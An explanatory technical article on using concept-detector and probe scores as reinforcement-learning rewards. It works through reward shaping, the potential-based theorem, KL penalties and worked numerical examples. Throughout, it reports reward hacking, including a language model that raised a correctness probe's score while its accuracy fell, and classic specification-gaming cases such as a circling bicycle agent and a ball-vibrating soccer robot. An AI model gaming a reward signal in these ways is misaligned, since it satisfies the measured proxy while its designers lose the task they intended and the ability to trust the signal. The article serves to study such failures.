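# Rewards from Concept Detectors: When They Preserve and When They Change What an Agent Learns to Optimize

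## Rewards, optimal policies and concept detectors

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model, by scoring its behaviour with a reward function and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A concept detector scores how strongly a named concept, such as "toxic" or "correct", is present in a situation, a text or a neural network's activations (the numbers its internal units take on as it processes an input). Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent internally, have mostly used these detectors to monitor or steer models, but a detector's score can also serve as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) proposed this for behaviour that takes too many resources to check directly, such as getting the facts right in a long answer. A reward also determines which behaviour counts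 as best, so a designer who adds a concept reward (a reward computed from a detector's score) to speed up learning may end up training the agent for something other than the intended task.

Arithmetic puzzles show the problem on a small scale. In the Countdown game, a player combines a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For example, 6, 7, 8 and 9 can make 24 as 8 × (6 ÷ (9 − 7)) (*Reinforcement Learning is all You Need*, 2025). In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a language model with about half a billion parameters on such puzzles. A short program gave each answer 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong equation that it could read, and 0 if it found no equation.

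Suppose an engineer finds that a small classifier can predict very accurately, from the model's activations alone, whether an answer will be right. The engineer wants to add the classifier's graded score to the reward, because the checker gives every wrong equation the same 0.1, which provides little guidance on hard puzzles. But the score only correlates with correctness. When Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the model on such a score alone, the score rose while the share of right answers fell.

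### States, returns and optimal policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses according to a policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

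What the agent should maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards from time t onward, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.2 three steps from now is worth 1.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.87, so the agent does better by taking a reward of 1 now. With γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth about 1.16, so waiting is better.

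The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. There is often more than one optimal policy. For example, if a Countdown puzzle has two correct equations, the model can write either, and every way of splitting its probability between them is optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) therefore works with the set of all optimal policies for a given reward function and discount factor, and this set is never empty.

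For language models, this setting usually takes a simpler form in which the prompt is the state, the entire answer is one action, and a single reward arrives at the end. Lambert explains that practitioners then set γ to 1 because there is no later step to discount. Conversations with several turns again involve longer sequences.

The task reward is the reward that defines what the designer wants done, before anyone adds to it. In the puzzle case, it is the checker's points. A task reward may itself be a proxy for something else. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which the designer cannot access, from the proxy reward used in training. In Countdown the two are nearly the same, except that the checker gives 0.1 points for a readable but wrong equation. They differ much more when the task is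 to hold a helpful conversation.

### How a concept detector is made

The engineer's classifier is a probe: a small classifier, often linear, that takes a network's activations as its input. Making one begins with labelled examples. Yeung and Ramaswamy let the model attempt many puzzles and used the checker to label each attempt right or wrong. For each attempt they recorded the activations of one layer at a single point, the marker that closes the model's written reasoning, just before it states its answer. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

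score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squashing function. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that give high scores to right attempts and low scores to wrong ones. Yeung and Ramaswamy also kept all attempts at the same puzzle together when they divided the data for fitting and testing, so the probe could not do well merely by recognising a puzzle.

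When no checking program exists, the labels have to come from elsewhere. Prasad and colleagues wanted to detect false claims in long answers, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, pick out the factual claims and grade each one with the help of web search. They then fitted probes to imitate its grades. These probes are somewhat more complex than a logistic regression because they combine activations from several positions in the text. Extra complexity does not always improve a probe much. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses probes to estimate value from a language model's hidden states. Its linear probe's estimates correlated with the target at 0.834, higher than those of any of seven neural-network probes, though the best of the seven had a slightly smaller average error (0.117 against 0.124). *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes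 earlier work in which linear probes predicted whether a model's answer would be correct before the model wrote it.

A concept activation vector is built from the same kind of data. A researcher collects inputs that show the concept and random inputs that do not, fits a linear classifier to their activations, and keeps only the direction from the random group towards the concept group. The detector's score is how far a new activation lies along that direction. The score is not a probability, unlike the output of a logistic probe, so the designer has to choose a scale before adding it to another quantity.

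Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Because only a few can be active at once, individual numbers, called features, tend to correspond to something a person can recognise. A researcher reads the texts on which a feature is large, gives it a name such as "insults", and can then use its size as a score. The weak point is the name, which is based on someone's reading of a sample of texts, so the feature may respond to more or less than the name suggests.

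Success with any of these methods shows that the activations carry information about the concept. Prasad and colleagues point out that showing the network uses this information requires a further experiment, in which the activations are changed to see whether the behaviour changes too.

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random example that has the concept than to a random example that does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.0. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe reached 0.98 on puzzles it was not fitted on, so it would put about 98 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. A probe for random points in the middle of the reasoning reached only 0.56.

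A high AUROC is less reassuring in a reward than in a monitor, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks examples. A detector that scores right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49 has the same AUROC as one that scores them 0.99 and 0.01, yet the two would give an agent incentives of very different strength. Prasad and colleagues also checked their probes for calibration, meaning that a score of 0.8 should correspond to an 80 percent chance that the concept is present. But both calibration and AUROC are measured on a fixed set of examples, and training changes what the agent produces, so the agent may soon write answers unlike any in the test set.

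### What the detector reads, and where its score goes

Some detectors take input only from the environment. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats a concept as a yes-or-no function of the state, for example whether a paddle's position is above zero. The paper uses the answers as inputs to the policy, but a designer could also base a reward on them. A toxicity classifier that takes only the finished text as input is the same kind of detector. An agent can raise such a detector's score only by changing its behavior.

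The engineer's probe reads the agent's own activations. Training changes the network's weights and therefore its activations, so the score may rise even if the agent writes the same answers as before. A designer can prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the network, which reads the agent's text and produces its own activations. Prasad and colleagues use the original model as the frozen copy, so their score depends only on the text, as the toxicity classifier's does. Yeung and Ramaswamy chose an intermediate option, a copy that stays fixed during each round of training and is updated to the latest version of the agent before the next.

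The designer must also decide whether to add the concept reward to the task reward or replace the task reward with it. Reward shaping means adding an extra reward F to the task reward R to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this from reward replacement, in which the agent trains on a substitute for R. The classical guarantees apply directly only to added rewards, so a replacement needs its own proof that ties it to the original task. Replacement is tempting when no task reward is easy to compute, as in the work of Prasad and colleagues. Their full reward also covers whether the text is legible and on topic, but they rely on the probe alone to judge whether the model has dealt properly with a false claim.

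Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score p as the only reward in one run (replacement) and multiplied it by the checker's points, R, in another. The product equals R + R × (p − 1), the task reward plus an extra term, although any reward can be rearranged this way. In practice, the checker still affects the total, so a readable wrong equation can earn at most 0.1, however high the probe's score.

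### Policy gradients and the KL penalty

Most of the language model experiments use policy gradient training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward function scores each one, and training then updates the model's weights to make each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward. This method differentiates the model's probabilities but not the reward, so the reward can come from a program that checks answers, a person or a probe.

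The update uses the reward minus a baseline to reduce noise. In the leave-one-out version, which Lambert describes and which Yeung and Ramaswamy use, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Because this baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. Suppose four attempts at a puzzle earn 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The right answer has a baseline of about 0.07 and counts as +0.93. The two readable wrong answers count as −0.27 each and the last as −0.40, so the update makes those three less probable. If all four attempts earn 0.1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle, so the engineer hopes the probe will provide a learning signal in such cases.

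Many designers also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) For each sampled answer, the training program takes the log probability under the model being trained, minus the log probability under the reference model, multiplies this difference by a coefficient β, and subtracts the result from the reward. Text that the reference model would almost never write therefore receives a large penalty. The symptoms Lambert lists for training that has gone too far, such as repeated text and switches of language, often involve text of this kind.

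The penalty also changes the best policy, which would otherwise put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of reward divided by β, then rescales them to sum to one. At β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.9 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 8,000, so a small penalty still allows a large shift towards higher-reward answers. Lambert and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* report that developers now often leave the penalty out, particularly when they train models to reason.

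### Three senses of "what an agent learns to optimize"

The phrase may refer to the training objective, which is the expected return under the total reward, minus any KL penalty. It may also refer to the optimal policies, which maximize this objective, or to the learned behaviour, which is what the network does after a finite number of updates from a particular starting point.

Adding a constant to the reward shows how the training objective, the optimal policies and the learned behaviour differ. Suppose the engineer adds one point for every answer, right or wrong. The training objective goes up by one, but the optimal policies stay the same because every answer gains equally. The learned behaviour may still change, because without a baseline the extra point makes each update noisier, and the noise can accumulate over a hundred updates.

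Learned behaviour can be far from optimal even when nothing is added to the original reward. An optimal policy would solve every solvable puzzle, but after 100 updates on the checker's points alone, Yeung and Ramaswamy's model solved 53.5 percent of its test puzzles on the first attempt, up from 28.6 percent.

The theorems about added rewards concern optimal policies. An added reward is policy-invariant if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The best-known result, the potential-based theorem, proves this for rewards equal to the discounted change in a score rather than the score itself. Bahrpeyma notes that a theorem of this type does not establish how a learner behaves in finite time, or even whether the added reward helps or hinders it. An agent can therefore train badly under a policy-invariant reward without contradicting the theorem, so an engineer who chooses such a reward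 still has to test whether the trained model solves puzzles.

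## Adding a detector's score to the reward: when the best policy changes

The simplest way to use a concept detector in training is to multiply its score by a weight w and add the result to the task reward at every step. Whether this changes the optimal policy depends on the weight, how often the agent can collect the score, and how much more task reward the best behaviour earns than the alternatives. A problem with four states is small enough to solve by hand.

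### An example with four states

An agent starts in state A, where it may wait or go to a junction, K. At K it may stay, exit to a goal G for a task reward of 1, or exit to a decoy D for a task reward of 0.5. The episode ends at G or D, no other move earns task reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With task reward alone, the best policy goes straight to K and then to G. Its value is 1 at K and 0.9 at A, and each step spent waiting or staying reduces the return by a further 10 percent.

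To speed up learning, the designer adds a detector for the concept "on the way to the goal". It scores 0.2 at K, 1.0 at D and 0 at A and G. The score at K is reasonable, while the score at D is a mistake. The agent receives w times the score each time it arrives in a state, and staying at K counts as arriving there again. With w = 1, the options at K have these values:

- exit to G: 1 + 0 = 1.0
- exit to D: 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5
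- stay forever: 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0

The best policy is now to stay at K forever and earn no task reward. Staying for a while and then leaving gives a lower total. If the agent stays n times and then takes an exit worth X, the total is 2.0 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + X × 0.9ⁿ. This is a weighted average of 2.0 and X, and it is below 2.0 because X is at most 1.5.

For any other weight w, exiting to G is still worth 1, exiting to D is worth 0.5 + w, and staying forever is worth 2w.

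| Weight w | Exit to G | Exit to D | Stay forever | Best choice at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | G |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | all tie |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | stay |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | stay |

The best policy changes at a weight of 0.5. Below that weight, the detector's mistake at D doesn't affect which policy is best. Above it, staying at K would still beat exiting to G even if the mistake were corrected, because the agent can collect the small, reasonable score at K without limit but the large, wrong score at D only once.

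The discount factor γ determines how much more a score matters when the agent can collect it at every step. Staying forever is worth 0.2w / (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 it is worth 20w and exceeds the value of G once w passes 0.05. With γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.4w, and at w = 1 the best policy exits to D instead. Exits of this kind also occur in practice. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which an agent satisfied its stated objective without doing what its designers intended, includes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for getting the red block's bottom face above a certain height, and it learned to flip the block over instead of lifting it.

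A detector can also change the best policy even if it gives every state the same score. If it adds the same bonus c on every arrival, staying at K is worth 10c and exiting to G is worth 1 + c, so staying is better when c exceeds 1/9 (about 0.11). A constant bonus does not change the best policy when every answer receives it exactly once, but here the agent can receive it more often by prolonging the episode.

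Many concept rewards are penalties, such as those for toxic text. If the designer subtracts the same scores instead of adding them, going from A to K and on to G is worth 0.9 − 0.2w, while waiting at A forever is worth 0. At any weight w above 4.5, the best policy never leaves A.

### A general limit on the damage

A designer rarely knows in advance which states a trained agent will reach or how the detector will score them. There is still a limit on the loss that requires only the largest possible bonus. Write J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π and B(π) for its expected discounted total of bonuses. If the bonus at each step lies between 0 and ε, then for every policy

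0 ≤ B(π) ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

Let π* be a policy with the highest task return and π′ one with the highest total of task return and bonuses. By definition π′ does at least as well as π* on the total:

J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*).

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*) ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

So adding the bonus lowers the best policy's task return by at most ε / (1 − γ). The same steps work for a penalty between 0 and ε, and for any other extra reward, such as a novelty bonus.

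No smaller general limit is possible. If the designer removes D from the example, the largest bonus per step is 0.2w and the limit is 2w. At a weight just above 0.5, the best policy stays at K and loses 1 unit of task return, which is just under the limit.

The limit grows with the horizon. A bonus of at most 0.01 per step can lower the original return by up to 0.1 with γ = 0.9, 1 with γ = 0.99 and 10 with γ = 0.999. Without discounting, a bonus of at most ε per step gives a limit of Tε for an episode of at most T steps.

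The limit also yields a safe weight. In a finite problem, some optimal policy makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so we need to compare only policies of this kind. If the best of them beats every other on task return by more than ε / (1 − γ), the bonus cannot displace it. At K, exiting to G beats exiting to D by 0.5. The largest bonus is w, so the limit is 10w, and the guarantee covers weights below 0.05. The true threshold is ten times higher, because the guarantee allows for an agent that collects D's score at every step, but reaching D ends the episode. A designer who relies on the limit alone may choose a weight too small to speed up learning much.

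The derivation does not involve accuracy, and a signal that is right about every step on the way to the goal can still change which policy is best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) uses a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent starts at the top left and earns 1 point for reaching the bottom right within 10,000 steps. The advice gives 1 point for every move right or down, and every shortest route consists entirely of such moves. Added directly to the reward without discounting, this advice would give a shortest route 38 points plus 1 for the goal. An agent that alternated between right and left until time ran out would collect 5,000 points without reaching the goal.

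### Tasks with a single answer

A language model that writes one answer and then stops has no equivalent of K, so it cannot collect the score repeatedly. What remains is a comparison like the one between G and D. If an answer y has task reward R(y) and detector score s(y), its total is R(y) + w × s(y). The best answer y* stays ahead of another answer y exactly when

w × (s(y) − s(y*)) < R(y*) − R(y).

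In words, the weight times the score difference must be smaller than the gap in task reward.

In Countdown, a correct equation earns 1 point and a readable wrong one earns 0.1, a gap of 0.9. Two probe scores can differ by at most 1, so any weight below 0.9 keeps correct equations ahead, however bad the probe is. At a weight of 1, a wrong equation that the probe scores at 0.98 gets a total of 1.08, which is higher than the 1.03 for a correct equation scored at 0.03.

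When task rewards are graded, a much smaller weight on the detector's score can change which output is best. Suppose the two best summaries of an article have task rewards of 0.70 and 0.68. At a weight of 0.1, their order reverses if the second summary's detector score is more than 0.2 higher than the first's. Over thousands of prompts, some of the gaps in task reward will be close to zero, so no weight large enough to be useful will preserve the best output for every prompt.

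Even when correct answers still earn the highest rewards, the bonus can break ties between them. If a puzzle has two correct equations, either is optimal under the task reward alone, but with the bonus only the one with the higher detector score is. Strictly speaking, then, the added reward is not policy-invariant. The agent still solves the puzzle, so the designer of a Countdown solver loses nothing unless they wanted varied answers.

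More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the model can produce the best answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model solved only about half its test puzzles even after training on the checker's points. On a hard puzzle, a model like this can choose among strategies that each succeed some of the time, and their task rewards can differ by far less than 0.9.

Suppose the model can approach such puzzles in two ways. If it works through the arithmetic as usual, it gives a correct equation 30 percent of the time and gets an average probe score of 0.34. If it instead ends its reasoning in a way that raises the probe score to 0.95 regardless of the equation, it has less room for checking and is correct 25 percent of the time. The checker awards an average of 0.37 points for the first method and 0.325 for the second, a difference of 0.045. The average probe score is 0.61 higher for the second method. At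 a weight of 0.1, this adds 0.061 to the second method's relative reward, so its total is higher even though its accuracy is five percentage points lower. The second method earns more once the weight exceeds about 0.074, which is less than a tenth of the 0.9 that looked safe for single answers.

The general limit still applies because its proof works for any set of policies, including those a particular network can reach. With one step and a weight of 0.1, the best reachable policy loses at most 0.1 of expected task reward. If every answer is readable, that is about 11 percentage points of accuracy.

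Small weights also have more influence during training than their size suggests. When every answer to a hard puzzle earns the same 0.1 from the checker, only the detector's scores make their rewards differ. In the leave-one-out method, the weight sets the size of the update, but the detector alone determines which answers become more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, also divides each reward's difference from the group's mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the checker's points tie, this division cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 produces as large an update as a weight of 1. This doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can greatly affect what the model learns in a few hundred updates.

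### With a KL penalty, there is no safe weight

A KL penalty holds the model close to its reference model, but it makes a concept reward less safe in one respect, because any concept reward that varies between answers, however small, then changes the optimum. Without the penalty, a small enough concept reward often leaves the best answer in place.

Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, π(y) the trained model's, and β the strength of the penalty. The model maximizes

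Σ π(y) × [R(y) + w × s(y)] − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires the quantity

R(y) + w × s(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

to be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the exponential rule described earlier, with a separate factor for the concept reward:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) × exp(w × s(y) / β) / Z,

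where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The concept reward therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(w × s(y) / β) before normalizing.

Normalizing removes this factor only if it is the same for every answer the reference model could give to the prompt. A probe that reads only the prompt, for example to score the puzzle's difficulty, would meet this condition. The engineer wants a score that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the factor differs between answers and normalizing doesn't remove it.

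The size of the change depends on w / β. For two answers whose scores differ by 0.5, the table gives the factor by which the concept reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other.

| Penalty strength β | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 12 | 148 |
| 0.02 | 12 | about 268,000 | about 72 billion |

With β = 0.02 and w = 0.5, an answer that the reference model would write once in a million attempts can end up with about a fifth of the total probability if it has the same task reward as the other answers and a detector score 0.5 higher. A weak KL penalty therefore gives little protection against rare answers that the detector scores wrongly.

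A concept reward that changes the optimal policy may make it better or worse. In a hypothetical puzzle, the reference model is equally likely to write a particular correct equation, with a task reward of 1, and a particular wrong one, with a task reward of 0.1. At β = 0.5 and with no concept reward, the optimal policy writes the correct equation about 86 percent of the time, because the penalty holds it back from 100 percent. With a concept reward of weight w = 0.5, that share rises to 90 percent if the probe scores the correct equation 0.4 higher than the wrong one, and falls to 80 percent if it scores the wrong one 0.4 higher. The share falls even though 0.5 is well below 0.9, the weight at which a wrong equation could overtake a correct one without the penalty.

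With a weaker penalty, the checker's reward outweighs the probe's error. At β = 0.1, the same probe error raises the share of wrong answers only from about 0.01 percent to 0.09 percent. But the checker gives two correct equations the same reward, so a difference of 0.4 in their probe scores turns an even split into 88 to 12. Lowering β to protect accuracy can therefore reduce variety among the correct answers.

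### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Researchers met the problem of the repeatable bonus long before anyone used a language model's activations as a reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, two skills that it had to learn together. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts, including the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, have it circling the goal.)

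Circling earned reward because the bicycle was rewarded for approaching the goal on one half of each circle and not penalised for moving away on the other half. If the goal is far off, each lap earns reward for approaching by one diameter, between 40 and 100 metres, and returns the bicycle to where it began. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle, so the agent could ride them with little risk of falling. They later got the agent to reach the goal.

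Circling earned a net positive reward, but that does not prove it was the best policy under their reward function. The agent may simply have found it first. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simplified version in which the best policy is clear. The bicycle moves along a short row of states. Each step earns −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 for each earlier step in the right direction, so a step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Going forward and back earns 1 in total, and without discounting the agent can repeat this until it has earned more than the goal reward, however large that is.

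Which policy is better depends on the discount factor γ. For an agent four steps from the goal with γ = 0.9, going forward and back forever is worth about 5.8, and riding to the goal is worth about 78. With γ = 0.999, going forward and back is worth about 501, and riding to the goal about 106. A designer who raised γ from 0.9 to 0.999 to make the agent more patient would therefore lead it to go forward and back forever instead of riding to the goal.

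*Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to go to it and vibrate against it as fast as possible. The entry gives no reward sizes or scores, but the mechanism is the same as at K. Touching the ball is part of playing soccer, so a detector for "touching the ball" could be right every time and still produce this behaviour, because the robot gets more reward by touching the ball again than by doing anything else with it. Language models rewarded for each good step of reasoning have likewise learned to repeat steps.

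Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to bonuses that are not changes in a potential function. A bonus that is a change in a potential function would penalize the bicycle for riding away from the goal and the robot for losing contact with the ball.

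## Rewarding changes in the score: the potential-based theorem and its conditions

A designer can stop an agent from circling like the bicycle by paying for changes in a score, so that the agent gains when the score rises and loses when it falls. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the exact form such payments must take. Choose a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′, add

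F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. Their theorem is that the task reward and the shaped reward then have exactly the same optimal policies. Nothing in it requires Φ to be accurate, so a designer may use a detector's score as the potential even if the detector makes mistakes. The result has a forerunner: *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar one in 1975.

### Why the payments cancel

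Take an agent that makes three moves, from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted payments are

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The agent receives γΦ(s₁) for arriving at s₁ and pays back the same amount when it leaves. The same happens at s₂. After n moves, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) complete the proof in *Calculus on MDPs* by noting that the agent does not choose its starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policies remain the best.

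The argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. Shaping shifts every policy's value equally, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. Klassen points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A trained agent within 0.01 of the best possible shaped return is also within 0.01 of the best possible task return.

In the four-state example, adding the detector's score at full weight made it best to stay at the junction K forever. Now let the same scores serve as potentials, with 0 at A and 0.2 at K. The goal G and the decoy D end the episode, and both get a potential of 0, whatever the detector's score there. With γ = 0.9, the options at K are worth:

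- exit to G: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.8
- exit to D: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.3
- stay forever: −0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.2, because each stay pays 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02

Under the task reward alone, these options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Each is now lower by 0.2, the potential of K, so G is still the best option by 0.5. The agent now gets 0.18 as soon as it moves from A to K, which is the early hint the designer wanted to give. A deduction on leaving K cancels this reward, so the whole route from A to G is still worth 0.9.

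This scheme works however large the weight is. If the designer multiplies the scores by 100, the three values become −19, −19.5 and −20, in the same order as before. The scheme is also safe in Klassen's simplified bicycle example. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back then earns a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

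### The potential must be zero where the episode ends

Suppose the designer forgets to reset the potential at D and leaves it at the detector's mistaken score of 1.0. Exiting to D is now worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.2,

which beats the 0.8 for exiting to G. The agent collects D's potential on arrival and never pays it back, because it never leaves. In this example any weight above about 0.56 is enough to make D the best choice.

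When an episode stops after n moves, the leftover shaping term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the agent ended up, and therefore on its choices. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removes this term by requiring the potential of the final state to be zero. He gives an example with two final states, one with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers almost always use a higher γ.

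Grześ had proposed in earlier work to give no shaping reward on the last move, but found that this does not solve the problem. The leftover is then the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on what the agent did.

The condition also applies to time limits. Suppose a robot's potential is the output of a detector for "near the door", and training cuts each episode off after 1,000 steps. A robot standing by the door at the cut-off keeps the reward it received for getting there. The designer has to set the potential to zero at the cut-off, although the same state can keep its usual potential when an episode passes through it.

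For a language model, the final state is the finished answer. Setting the score to zero there is awkward, because a correctness detector usually has the most information when the answer is complete.

### What the necessity half rules out

The theorem also has a converse. Ng, Harada and Russell write in their abstract that any other change to the reward may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). The one exception they make, familiar from utility theory, is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number and adding a constant.

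Jenner and colleagues prove that if an extra reward is not a discounted change in any potential, there must be two endless paths from the same state on which it adds up to different totals. Suppose the first path collects 0.25 more extra reward than the second. In a task where the agent can choose either path and the second earns 0.2 more task reward, the second path is better for the task, but the extra reward gives the first a higher combined total.

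The same reversal can happen in the four-state problem. Adding the plain score at a weight of 0.25 was harmless when D's task reward was 0.5. If that reward were 0.8, the same bonus would change the best policy, because exiting to D would be worth 1.05, more than the 1.0 for exiting to G.

So a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task reward can rely only on potential-based rewards. Jenner and colleagues show that these remain the only safe ones even if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that different actions can lead to different next states. Without that condition, other rewards can also be safe. For example, if a coin is tossed at every step whatever the agent does, a bonus for heads is not potential-based, but it adds the same expected amount to every policy and so does not change which policies are optimal.

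The converse concerns all the tasks a bonus might be added to, so it does not show that a particular bonus will damage the one task a designer usually has. The additive bonus at a weight of 0.25, for example, failed the general test but was still safe for its task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, including many that are not potential-based. But checking such a change generally requires knowing how much better the best policy is than the others, which the designer does not know before training.

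### A potential is a first guess at value

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can help only by changing how the agent learns that policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains this effect for a large class of learning methods that keep a Q-value for each action in each state. A Q-value estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, Q-learning shifts the Q-value of the action just taken some fraction of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state.

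Wiewiora compares two learners. The first receives the shaping reward and starts with, for example, every Q-value at zero. The second receives no shaping reward but starts with the same Q-values plus Φ(s) in each state s. Suppose both take the exit from K to G, and each update moves the estimate halfway to its target. The first learner receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.4. The second receives 1, so its estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is also an increase of 0.4. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners' estimates change by the same amount at every update, as long as the learners have the same experiences.

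The learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as nearly all learners of this kind do. The second learner's Q-values in state s are all higher by Φ(s), so the differences between actions are the same for both learners. A detector used as a potential therefore supplies the agent's first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites that guess. Wiewiora recommends skipping the shaping when the problem is small enough and putting the guesses straight into the Q-table.

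The ideal potential for a state is its true optimal value. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that with this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for a best action and negative for every other. At K, where the optimal value is 1, the shaped reward would be 1 − 1 = 0 for exiting to G, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for exiting to D, and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for staying, so the agent would be penalized for a mistake immediately. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential has to be an approximation. Klassen describes a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and each attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time. A natural guess for the value of a state at distance d from the goal is then −d / 0.8.

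*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) proves that the guarantee still holds when the potential Φ depends on the whole history of states rather than only the current one. Volunteers named subgoals for navigation and robot-arm tasks, and the potential rose each time the agent reached the next subgoal and stayed up afterwards. The agent learned faster with this potential than with one that is high only at the subgoals, although both have the same guarantee. The extension also covers a detector whose input is everything a language model has written so far.

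### A shift that should not matter

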